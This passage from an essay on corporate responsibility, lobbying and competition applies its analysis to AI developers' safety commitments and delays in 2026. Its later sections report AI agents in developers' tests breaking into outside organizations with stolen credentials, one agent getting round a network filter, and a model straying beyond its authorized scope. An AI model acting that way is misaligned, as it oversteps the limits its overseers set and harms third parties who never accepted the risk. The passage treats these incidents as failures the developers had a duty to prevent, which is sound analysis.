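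DuPont's change of mind about CFCs is harder to judge. It was the largest producer of these chemicals, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damaged the ozone layer. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, writes that DuPont had lobbied against limits for decades, once warning the US Senate of "tremendous economic dislocation". In March 1988 it suddenly called for a worldwide end to CFC production. European producers went on objecting, but governments agreed to a complete phase-out under the Montreal Protocol and later treaties.

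DuPont had already invested in substitutes, and a strict worldwide ban would take customers from European rivals that were less prepared. Joseph Glass, a DuPont director, said there was "tremendous market potential" because so much of the old trade was about to disappear. Grey claims only that profit was probably one of several motives. A panel of scientists had reported the same month that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, which would have given even a firm without substitutes a reason to reconsider. Grey also suspects a commercial motive behind a 2015 letter in which Europe's six largest oil and gas companies asked for a worldwide price on carbon, since that would hurt coal more than gas.

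In Grey's model, two firms each decide whether to invest in a clean technology, and the government then sets a pollution tax under pressure from both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clean plant costs 500 a year and attracts no customers by itself, so nobody builds one. If a firm expects a tax on its dirty rival to bring it 60 new customers, each worth 10 in profit, the plant earns 600 and is worth building. The firm then lobbies for the tax, and in some cases the government would not have acted without its support. Grey finds that whenever lobbying causes a switch to clean production in this way, society as a whole is better off. But the tax ends up higher than the harm justifies, because a firm that doesn't pay it wants its rival to pay as much as possible.

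A firm can also gain by campaigning for weak rules and then behaving better than they require. de Bettignies and Robinson (2015), in *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?*, explain this with a model in which some workers care about society as well as their pay. Such a worker will accept a lower wage if taking the job means that the firm does less harm. Before subtracting what it spends on lobbying, the firm earns

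π(a) + ρ[S(a) − S(ā)]

where *a* is the amount of harmful activity the firm chooses and ā is the higher amount the law allows. π is profit, *S* is profit and the public's welfare taken together, and ρ is the weight the worker gives to *S*. The part in brackets is the good the worker does by taking the job, since someone else would have gone up to the legal limit. When the firm lobbies for a looser limit, the worker can do more good by staying below it, so the firm can pay less.

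If politicians care only about the public, they set the best limit, and the firm's good behaviour makes no difference to anyone. If they also want money, the firm always buys at least a slightly looser limit. De Bettignies and Robinson find that the firm's good behaviour then helps the public on balance if politicians are cheap to buy, but that the waste from lobbying outweighs the good if they are expensive. Even when good behaviour helps, it partly repairs damage that the firm's own lobbying made possible. Their paper mentions an allegation that BP signed a letter urging the British government to act on climate change while lobbying against compulsory limits in America. A legislator who sees a firm doing more than the law requires should therefore also find out what it has been asking for in private.

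### Testing a firm's request

Legislators can't know a firm's motives for requesting a rule, but they can compare the request with the firm's conduct. They might begin by asking whether the rule would require more than the firm already does. If all five firms have adopted a measure and one of them proposes making it compulsory, the rule adds nothing to that firm's costs today and removes no competitive disadvantage. It may still be useful because it stops any of them from dropping the measure next year. A request means more when the rule would make the firm change. The potters who wanted to keep children under ten out of the works were apparently asking for more than most of them did themselves.

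A rule's effect on small competitors is a good check on the intentions of the firm proposing it. The large firm that proposes a flat charge of 300 can say whether it would accept a fee of 3.50 a unit, which pays for the same tests but leaves it with 950 instead of 1,000. If it insists on the flat charge, it ought to explain how that charge benefits the public. It may have a good reason, for example that firms can easily hide unit sales.

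A firm should also be willing to let others write the details of a rule. Legislators need the firm's evidence, but the firm can also propose a limit that only its patented method can meet, or a test that its own product passes easily. If it supports a rule only in its own wording, it probably cares about something other than safety. Refusing one amendment is much weaker evidence of this, because outsiders sometimes draft bad rules.

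Finally, legislators can look at whether the firm paid for safety before asking for a rule. Giving up 600 a year for three years is fairly good evidence that a firm takes the danger seriously, while a firm that only promises to start when its rivals do has risked nothing. But DuPont would have passed this test too, because it had spent money on substitutes before it changed sides, and that spending gave it a reason to want the ban. A sincere small firm may also fail the test if it could not have survived paying alone.

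These questions are most useful when asked together. A firm that has paid for safety for years, accepts a fee that spares small rivals, and lets independent experts draft the standard would gain little from the rule except protection from being undercut. But legislators can learn almost nothing about whether the public needs the rule from the request of a firm that has paid nothing and wants a flat charge in its own wording.

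### Whether a selfish motive matters

One could object that none of this should affect the decision. If the standard prevents 7,500 in harm and costs 3,000, it protects the neighbours equally well whether the firm that campaigned for it cared about them or about its market share. A legislator who rejected a good rule to spite a greedy firm would leave the neighbours at risk. Grey adds that in some of his cases a government can protect the public only with the support of a firm that expects to profit.

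Legislators seldom know the figures as well as the firm does, so they have to rely partly on what it tells them about costs, dangers and alternatives. A firm that will profit from a particular answer is an unreliable source. Many different rules would prevent the same harm, and a selfish firm will recommend the one that does its rivals the most damage. Suppose each unit made without the safety measure does 15 of harm, and the state taxes it by that amount. A firm that would have to spend 20 per unit to adopt the measure in its old factory will pay the tax instead. If a rival with a modern factory persuades the state to set the tax at 25, the first firm will spend 20 to prevent 15 of harm, and society will lose 5 on every unit.

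A firm's selfish motive for wanting a rule is a reason to doubt its testimony, and therefore the parts of the rule that depend on that testimony alone. It doesn't count against a rule whose benefits legislators can confirm from other sources. If independent engineers agree that the measure costs 6 and prevents 15, the firm's motive doesn't matter. But if only the firm says that safety requires tests costing 300 a year, legislators should check with somebody else before they agree.

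### What current AI laws level

Of the main laws on advanced AI, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a standard. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks to the public, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on transparency. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents.

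| Law | Main threshold | Dates | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations to train the model | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over 500 million dollars a year | Since January 2026 | 1 million dollars for each violation |
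| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 calculations and revenue over 500 million dollars a year | From January 2027 | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones |

The two American laws do less to equalize safety spending than they seem to, because each developer largely decides what its own plan contains. If one developer promises strict tests and a rival's plan is modest, each has to do only what it promised. The laws stop both from quietly abandoning their promises, and they let customers and journalists compare the plans. But they don't make the rival spend as much on safety, and they may discourage developers from making ambitious promises.

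The penalties differ even more than the duties. In the earlier example, a two-month delay would cost the developer 60 million. If its published plan required the delay, the developer could ignore the plan, pay a fine of 1 million in California and be 59 million better off, unless it committed several violations or lost customers' trust. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of 10 billion could face a fine of up to 300 million. If the authorities imposed the full amount, delaying would be cheaper on average than breaking the rules when the chance of being caught was more than one in five. The European law therefore puts more pressure on rivals if the authorities are willing to impose large fines.

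The revenue thresholds sensibly spare most new companies the paperwork, but a developer with little revenue may still be able to build a dangerous model. The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model below the computation threshold. Commissioners in the 1860s had a similar worry about regulating Birmingham's factories but not its workshops.

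Separate state laws can also add up to a heavy fixed cost, even if each requires little. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. If three states each required paperwork costing 100 a year, the total would be the 300 that drove the small firm out of business. States can prevent this by accepting one another's forms. None of the three laws in the table requires developers to buy insurance or obtain a licence before they release a model, so the people at risk still depend heavily on ordinary negligence law.

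### Rivals abroad

A national rule can't bind a factory in another country. Suppose all five firms now make each unit for 96 and charge 106. A foreign firm that leaves out the measure still makes each unit for 90 and can undercut them. If the danger comes from using the product, the state can ban the sale of versions without the measure, wherever they were made, as it does with cars that have poor brakes. But if the danger comes from making the product, border inspectors will find nothing wrong with the goods.

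The European Union faced this problem with carbon emissions. Its own steel and cement makers must hold permits for the carbon they emit, while foreign producers often pay nothing. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge based on the price of those permits, less any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Most small importers are exempt. In the five-firm industry, a charge of 6 on each import from a careless firm would raise its cost from 90 to 96. If the foreign firm had already paid its own government 4 for the same harm, the charge would be 2. The charge protects careful firms in their home market but doesn't help their exports, which still cost 96 against their rivals' 90.

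AI is like the cars in that a government can set conditions for selling a model to its citizens. The EU's Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. But AI is also like the steel, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers during testing and commits serious crimes. A developer that doesn't sell in Europe can run careless tests without breaking any European rule. Officials would also find it harder to verify safety tests in a foreign laboratory than emissions from a foreign steelworks. Protection against such accidents depends on agreement between governments.

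*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes a common argument against AI regulation, that the country with the fewest rules will win a race on which its security depends. Abiri says this argument rests on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that a lead in AI lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safety rules gets only a brief advantage. The second assumption is that rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The third assumption is that speed makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it does the opposite, because unregulated developers would put tools for propaganda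 and biological weapons within more people's reach and might release systems that nobody could control.

The point about short leads won't reassure someone who thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive, because a delay of a few months could erase it. Environmental rules may also be a poor guide, since steelmakers don't usually expect whichever firm finishes first to take most of the market. The argument about safety is stronger, because a government that lets its developers take risks exposes its own citizens first.

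His title also suggests two different situations. In the first, a country is safer with rules whatever others do, so it should adopt them at once and needs no treaty. In the second, each country gains by dropping its rules, but all of them lose when everyone does. Governments are then in the same position as the five firms, and a country that regulates alone is at a disadvantage. Abiri mostly argues that countries are in the first situation. That seems right for dangers at home, such as a model that helps a local criminal make a weapon, while the second fits dangers that would reach everybody wherever they began.

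A country may gain from regulating even if it acts alone. Suppose the five firms sell a tenth of their 500 units abroad and lose all those sales after the rule, while a border charge protects their home market. They lose 500 in profit, and the measure costs 2,700 on the remaining 450 units. If careless foreign firms make the other 50, they cause 750 in expected harm to their own neighbours. Total expected harm falls from 7,500 to 750, at a combined cost of 3,200.

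## Deciding what the firm must do while no rule exists

A country willing to regulate alone may still need years to pass a law, and until then the one firm paying for safety has to compete with four careless rivals. The firm must keep making its own units as safe as it can, but it can also try to change its situation. Asking for a rule costs it the least. It can then seek an agreement with its rivals, promise to do more if they do too, or accept a larger loss by warning people of the danger, selling less or closing.

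### Asking for the rule

Heath would let a firm use competition as an excuse only if it has lobbied for a system that would have removed the pressure. According to Silver and Garofalo, he thinks firms have a duty to lobby in this way in any industry that regularly exploits market failures. The condition is a good test of the excuse, because a manager who says "we would stop if the others had to" is claiming to want a rule, and there is little reason to believe him if he has never asked for one.

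Heath's earlier norms of good sportsmanship in business asked less of firms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists among them refusing to lobby against regulations that correct market imperfections. A firm could meet that norm by keeping quiet, whereas the later condition requires it to speak up.

Few firms can say they couldn't afford to lobby for a rule. Even a workshop with three employees, which can't keep a lobbyist in the capital, can write a letter. Silver and Garofalo think that lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a firm at a competitive disadvantage, and that firms have their own interest in keeping the market honest. In the five-firm industry, a rule would raise the lone firm's profit from 400 to 1,000 a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the gain would total 6,000, so a campaign costing 60 would pay for itself if it made the rule just over one percentage point more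 likely.

Lobbying is cheap, so it can't excuse much by itself. A careless firm that saves 600 a year by leaving out the measure could spend 60 of that lobbying for a rule it doesn't expect to get. It would keep 540, and its neighbours would be no safer. Lobbying can support an excuse that a firm already has, but a firm that can afford the measure must adopt it, even if it also lobbies.

The lobbying also has to be sincere. *Lobbying and the responsible firm*, a research review, lists four things to look at: what the firm asks for, how it asks, how the lobbying fits with the rest of the firm, and whether the firm helps create conditions in which others can lobby responsibly. The lone firm should therefore ask for a standard that protects the public and give officials its true costs. For example, it should tell them that it could have earned 560 by charging 104. Its sales staff shouldn't dismiss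 a danger that its lobbyists call serious.

A review of Heath's work in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal mentions another limit, that firms shouldn't game the rules by rent seeking, which means using political influence to take money from others instead of earning it. Silver and Garofalo would deny their excuse altogether to a firm that has captured its regulator. Such a firm can hardly say that competition left it no choice when it has used the law to protect itself from competitors.

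Many firms also pay a trade association to speak for them. *Lobbying and the responsible firm* calls this part of a firm's "political supply chain", because the firm outsources the work and has less control over it than over its own staff. An association speaks for many members, so its position may differ from any one member's. But a firm that knows what its association is doing and keeps paying shares responsibility for it. If the lone firm spends 60 asking for the rule and pays 100 in dues to an association that spends half its budget trying to defeat the rule, 50 of the firm's money goes toward opposing its own request.

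The firm should first try to change the association's position. If that fails, it can tell legislators publicly that the association doesn't speak for it, refuse to fund the campaign, or resign. Open dissent by a single member may achieve more than expected. According to the same review, associations become fairly ineffective when their industry is divided, as European carmakers were over carbon dioxide limits.

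### Whether voluntary measures weaken support for a law

A careful firm might fear that its own good conduct will make a rule seem unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this fear in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described voluntary steps companies might take and asked again. The versions differed in whether companies promised containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and in whether all or half of the companies in the industry took part.

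Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for the strict rule in all three groups. In simulations reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if every company took the weaker step, and 4% if every company took the more demanding one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each did. An industry that wants to avoid a law can therefore get most of the benefit from a weak promise, as long as every company makes it.

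The figures come from simulations about matters like packaging, and people may be harder to satisfy when their lives are at risk. Two other studies, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced a new practice, public support for a law requiring it could rise, though the effect varied with people's politics. The two results are compatible because Malhotra and his colleagues asked about rules stricter than what the companies had offered, while the other studies measured support for making the companies' own practice compulsory. A firm's example may help turn its practice into law and also make it harder to pass anything stronger.

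There is little risk that the lone firm's measure will delay a law, since it is only one of five firms in the industry. It should still say, whenever it publicises the measure, that the law ought to require it. The risk is greater when all five firms act together. In the economic model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), self-regulation saves administrative costs for the public but also causes delays.

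### Agreeing with rivals

Despite that risk, an agreement among the five firms would protect their neighbours sooner than a law that might never pass. *Doing Good Together* (Claassen and Gerbrandy, 2018) treats such agreements as a middle course between waiting for government and acting alone, which can amount to "corporate suicide" in a fiercely competitive market. In one of its examples, clothing brands agreed to pay factories slightly more for each garment to improve workers' conditions after the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. They expected this to raise shop prices by 1% to 7%. In another, city supermarkets in Britain wanted to discourage binge drinking by limiting evening sales of cheap mixed drinks, but a supermarket that did this alone would have lost customers to the others.

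Competition law may forbid both schemes. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those that improve production or promote progress while giving consumers "a fair share of the resulting benefit". Claassen and Gerbrandy wrote in 2018 that the European Commission judged agreements by their effect on consumers and generally didn't count benefits to anyone else. If the five firms agreed to adopt the measure and their price rose to 106, buyers would pay 3,000 more a year and neighbours would avoid 7,500 in harm. On that approach, an official would count the 3,000 against the agreement and leave out the 7,500, because the neighbours don't buy the product.

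Claassen and Gerbrandy want officials to count both, but accept that firms have no authority to settle such a trade-off themselves. Buyers can go elsewhere if only the lone firm raises its price, but if all five do, they have to pay, much as they have to pay a tax. The agreement works only because it leaves no careless supplier to undercut the others, and this also makes it coercive.

Claassen and Gerbrandy propose making the decision in three stages. The firms propose an agreement and show what it would cost and achieve. The competition agency reviews it, weighing the public benefit as well as the price. If the agency's decision is controversial, parliament can overrule it by passing a law. When parliament could step in and doesn't, Claassen and Gerbrandy treat that as tacit consent.

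The last step is the weakest, because one reason they give for turning to agreements is that a deadlocked parliament can't regulate. The same deadlock would stop it from overruling a bad agreement, and its silence would show only that it couldn't act. It would help if the agreement lapsed after two years unless the agency renewed it in public. The firms would then have to keep justifying it, and they would have less reason to use it as a permanent substitute for a law.

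Critics also fear that firms will justify price-fixing by claiming it serves the public. Claassen and Gerbrandy answer that competition officials already know how to look for this. When makers of washing powder defended a cartel by saying it improved their products' environmental performance, the Commission replied that this aim didn't require them to coordinate their prices. The five firms likewise need to agree on the measure but not on prices. If they also agreed to charge 110, each would earn 1,400 instead of 1,000, and buyers would pay another 2,000 a year for no extra safety.

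### The antitrust risk for AI developers

American AI developers face a similar problem with less guidance. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits combinations in restraint of trade. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cooperate on safety in the areas where they compete. They share testing protocols and publicly commit to common thresholds for releasing models. A company that helps set a threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

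Courts usually judge this kind of cooperation by the "rule of reason". According to AI Central, they ask whether the cooperation stays reasonably close to its legitimate purpose and whether the firms have shaped the standards to suit themselves. A sincere motive is therefore no defence if the effect is to keep competitors out. The article's main example is Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to search critical infrastructure for security flaws with its Mythos model. Members could use a version of the model that others couldn't, and a commentator in ProMarket argued that this might break the law.

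Until the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, federal guidelines described some forms of cooperation between firms that the authorities would normally not challenge. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement. The comment period closed in May, but the agencies had not issued a replacement when AI Central wrote. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. One respondent, the ICLE, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for joint research, which any two firms together would exceed in an industry of five equal firms.

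Developers can keep cooperating while they wait for a rule. Publishing a test that anybody may use is fairly safe legally, because it restricts nobody's sales. A joint promise to hold back every new model for three months is much riskier, since it limits what customers can buy. It would be easier to defend if outside testers needed the three months, if small developers could join on the same terms, and if each firm remained free to set its prices. If the firms are unsure whether a plan is legal, they can ask the Justice Department to review it before they carry it out, and they have good reason to do so. Uncertainty about joint plans is a poor reason for a developer to drop precautions it can take alone.

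### Promising to act if others do

A firm that can't get an agreement can still promise to adopt a precaution, either whatever its rivals do or only if they adopt it too. The conditional promise protects the firm from being undercut. The Staffordshire potters in effect made one when they asked Parliament to bind them all.

Conditional promises can fail even when everyone is sincere. If each of the five firms promises to start once the other four have started, none will start. A better promise is for each firm to start on 1 January if all five have signed by 1 December. No firm then risks losing 600 a year by going first. A single refusal still blocks the plan, so a firm that can bear some loss might promise to start once three of the others have signed.

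A firm can fairly attach conditions to a promised precaution only if it doesn't already owe that precaution. The lone firm can't tell its neighbours that it will stop endangering them once its rivals stop endangering other people. But it can reasonably set conditions on holding its price at 100 to keep customers away from careless rivals, or on an extra delay after its own careful tests have found nothing wrong.

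Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important recent case. In 2023 the company pledged to stop developing more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

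The company's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses for three. No rival reaches the dangerous capability during the pause, so the world gets three more months to prepare. If its rivals are level with it, they reach that capability on the original date, and the pause gives the world very little extra time. Making a pause conditional on a lead therefore takes into account how much good the pause would do, as well as how much it would cost.

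Critics can answer that the old pledge mattered most when competition was close. A developer with a long lead can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs a promise. A promise that lapses when rivals catch up gives the public no protection when a company is tempted to cut corners. It also gives the rivals less reason to hold back, because each can now use the others as an excuse. A developer that judges for itself whether its lead is significant can nearly always find a reason to doubt it.

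The company could reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would break. That is true, but people may have relied on the absolute promise. Some employees may have joined because of it, and some legislators may have thought a law was less urgent. A company that withdraws such a pledge should at least say so plainly, explain what has changed, and ask for a rule to replace the pledge.

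Whether Anthropic was entitled to change its pledge depends on what the pledge covered. If going ahead without adequate safeguards would expose people to an unreasonable risk, the company had a duty to stop, and it couldn't make that duty conditional on what anyone else did. To justify going ahead, it would have to show that the same people would face at least as great a risk if it stopped. If the pledge also covered cases where the danger was slight or speculative, the company was free to attach conditions in those cases.

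Most conditional pledges depend on rivals' restraint, but OpenAI once made one that depended on a rival's carefulness. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise could end a race between two careful developers, since neither would have to cut corners for fear of the other. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and competitors rarely think highly of each other's caution.

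### Warning people, selling less or leaving

Suppose the measure costs 12 a unit, no rule is expected and the rivals have refused every proposal. The firm can afford to fit 83 of its 100 units. It should tell the people at risk about the other 17. A neighbour who knows about the danger can keep her children away from the fence, complain to her representative or consult a lawyer. The firm may lose customers and face lawsuits as a result, but it should still warn her. The warning doesn't replace the precaution, because she hasn't agreed to the risk merely by hearing about it.

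AI developers have to take more care over what they publish. If a developer discovers that its model can help somebody make a weapon, publishing a detailed account might give the same help. The developer can instead give the details to the government and to other developers whose models may have the same fault, and tell the public only that the fault exists and how serious it is.

The firm might also shrink. If 20 of its 100 customers would pay 112 for a unit made safely, it could serve only them and earn 200 a year without endangering anyone. The other 80 would probably go to careless rivals, whereas closing would send all 100 there. In the table, the rivals take every customer the firm gives up. The last row uses the lesser measure, which costs 5 a unit and prevents 6 of harm.

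| What the firm does | Its yearly profit | Harm it does | Harm rivals do with its former customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Sells 20 safe units at 112 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Sells 100 units and fits 83 | 4 | 255 | 0 |
| Sells 100 units with the lesser measure | 500 | 900 | 0 |

If we look only at total harm, the firm should stay and fit 83 units. But if its rivals would endanger different people, the firm's neighbours may refuse to bear the remaining 255. If they refuse, the firm should shrink or close. The argument for staying therefore applies mainly where the same people are in danger whoever makes the product.

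### Staying because a careless firm would take its place

Even then, to justify staying, the firm must first show how much of its business rivals would take over if it left. With the lesser measure it does 900 of harm, so staying reduces total harm only if rivals would replace more than 60% of its sales. If it fits 83 units, that threshold falls to 17%. Sales figures from a month when a strike or fire closed the works would be better evidence than the managers' opinion.

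The firm must also show that it is safer than its rivals. In the AI industry, every leading developer could say that it has to stay in the market because the others are less careful. If five firms each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong, and people inside a firm can't easily tell whether theirs is one of them. Outside testers should therefore compare the firms' products and methods.

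The firm also affects its rivals. It may raise their standards, if they copy its methods or if its evidence helps to bring about a rule. It may also make them hurry. Suppose competition from the firm leads its four rivals to skip some checks, which adds 2 of harm to each of their 400 units, or another 800 a year. With the lesser measure, the firm's presence then accounts for 1,700 of harm, and closing would have left only 1,500. This matters particularly in a race to build more capable AI, where a careful developer's latest model may push the others to release theirs sooner.

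Managers can easily abuse the argument, for example by comparing staying open with closing and ignoring less harmful ways of staying open. A firm that chooses the lesser measure can truthfully say that it causes 900 of harm, less than the 1,500 if it closed, but it could have stayed open and caused only 255. It chose the lesser measure because that earns 500 instead of 4. Even if its investors insisted on 200 a year, it could have fitted 66 units.

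A firm can also let its worst rival set the standard. If careless firms cause 15 of harm per unit and this firm causes 9, it can call itself the better choice. If their harm rises to 20, it can let its own rise to 14 and still make that claim. To prevent this, the firm should state in advance how much harm it would consider too much, whatever its rivals do, and let someone outside the firm decide whether it has reached that limit.

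The argument may also justify less than a firm wants it to. A developer that has to stay in business to do safety research needs income and access to capable models, but that doesn't mean it has to release the most capable model first, or release it this month. It could sell its existing products and stay close behind the leaders while another firm releases first. If its managers say it must lead, they should explain what safety work they could do in the lead that they couldn't do a few months behind.

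## Applying the test to the AI developers of 2026

Developers who insist on leading the industry ought to explain what they can do for safety only from the front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that a careful developer raises the standards of the others. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, but he concedes that it works to some extent from behind and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. He doesn't estimate how much leading helps to raise standards or how much it speeds up the field, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead does more good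 than harm.

### What the companies held back

The essay appeared on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to improve its alignment, or how closely it behaves as people intend.

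Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the state of the art, during which it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei fears that models will otherwise build their successors (recursive self-improvement) faster than people can study them.

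OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They wrote that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security, and that this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

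### Repairs and sacrifices

Some of this spending repairs the developers' own failures. KTVU lists a series of break-ins by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI announced that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had broken into three organizations. Meta and Google later disclosed similar intrusions during tests, Meta into one company and Google into three.

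The danger came from the developers' own research, and nobody at the affected organizations had agreed to the risk. The missing precaution also seems to have been cheap, at least in Meta's case, where a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access. So the developers owed outsiders proper isolation of their agents, and they make no sacrifice by paying for it now. It is no defense that four leading companies made similar mistakes. The tug owners in The T.J. Hooper were held liable even though hardly anyone in their trade supplied a radio.

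OpenAI's September pause seems to count mostly as a repair. The Press Trust of India reported that the company acted after an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI was trying to stop its own agents from doing things nobody had authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. A developer does the public no favour by holding back a model with a fault like this.

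Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to classify. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had already acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, and said that every leading developer should act as if that attack had happened to it. Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If some of those would have let a thief copy the weights, the company had a duty to fix them before it trained a more dangerous model. Anthropic would presumably have done part of this work anyway, because the weights are among its most valuable property.

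The 14-day wait more plausibly goes beyond duty, since it guards against a danger that has not yet materialized. No one can put a reliable probability on that danger, so Hand's formula can't determine whether a developer owes the wait. However, a wait that gives researchers time to study a new model should improve their estimate of the risk, and two weeks costs fairly little, so a developer may owe this kind of precaution even while the experts disagree.

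The public evidence on the intrusions therefore counts against any claim of sacrifice by all four companies. The public lacks the evidence to judge Anthropic's delay and its waiting period, because only Anthropic knows how weak its security was and how dangerous it expects the next model to be.

### What the delays cost

Outsiders know roughly how long the companies held back but very little about what they lost. The table's claims about cost come from the companies, as quoted by NDTV Profit, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

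| What the company held back | What it says about the cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, February to June | It probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months | When customers got the model, but not when it was ready |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November to January | The delay is "very substantial" | Neither the original date nor the new one |
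| OpenAI's training and evaluation, from September | A "real competitive cost" | No figure for the loss |

Companies have more reason to be careful in a share prospectus, where a false statement can bring lawsuits. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights. The company also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay was real but weaker evidence of a loss, since companies use the part that warns investors to list whatever might go wrong.

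Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy.

A developer that starts training a model six weeks late can still sell its existing products. Anthropic also kept releasing new ones in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models on 9 November. A developer can also use the idle computers to serve customers or run experiments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 5 billion a month and its next model would add 500 million a month. If the model arrives six weeks late and customers wait for it, the developer loses 750 million. If 5% of its existing customers also move to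 a rival for two years, it loses another 6 billion. Amodei's claim could be true in either case, but only the second would be a serious competitive injury.

He argues that six weeks matters because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This gives his argument some support, because six weeks of lost progress at that speed equals twelve weeks at the old one. But the same estimate also makes the delay look small, since a developer that loses six weeks out of a year at the new speed still makes as much progress as it would have in 92 weeks at the old one.

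In June 2026, Anthropic had to stop offering two models for more than two weeks because of American export controls, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Anthropic can't count this loss among the things it gave up for safety, because the government imposed it.

The delays may also have prevented less harm than the companies hoped, because other developers kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Chinese developers, however, would not simply catch up by the length of the delay, because they learn from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind the Americans and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could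 not learn from American work. It also argues that the sales American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

Part of the benefit doesn't depend on rivals. If Anthropic keeps its agents inside their test environment, the three organizations that Claude broke into are safer whatever Google does. The replacement effect is a stronger objection to the measures against recursive self-improvement, because a disaster at any developer might reach everybody.

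### Whether either company is alone

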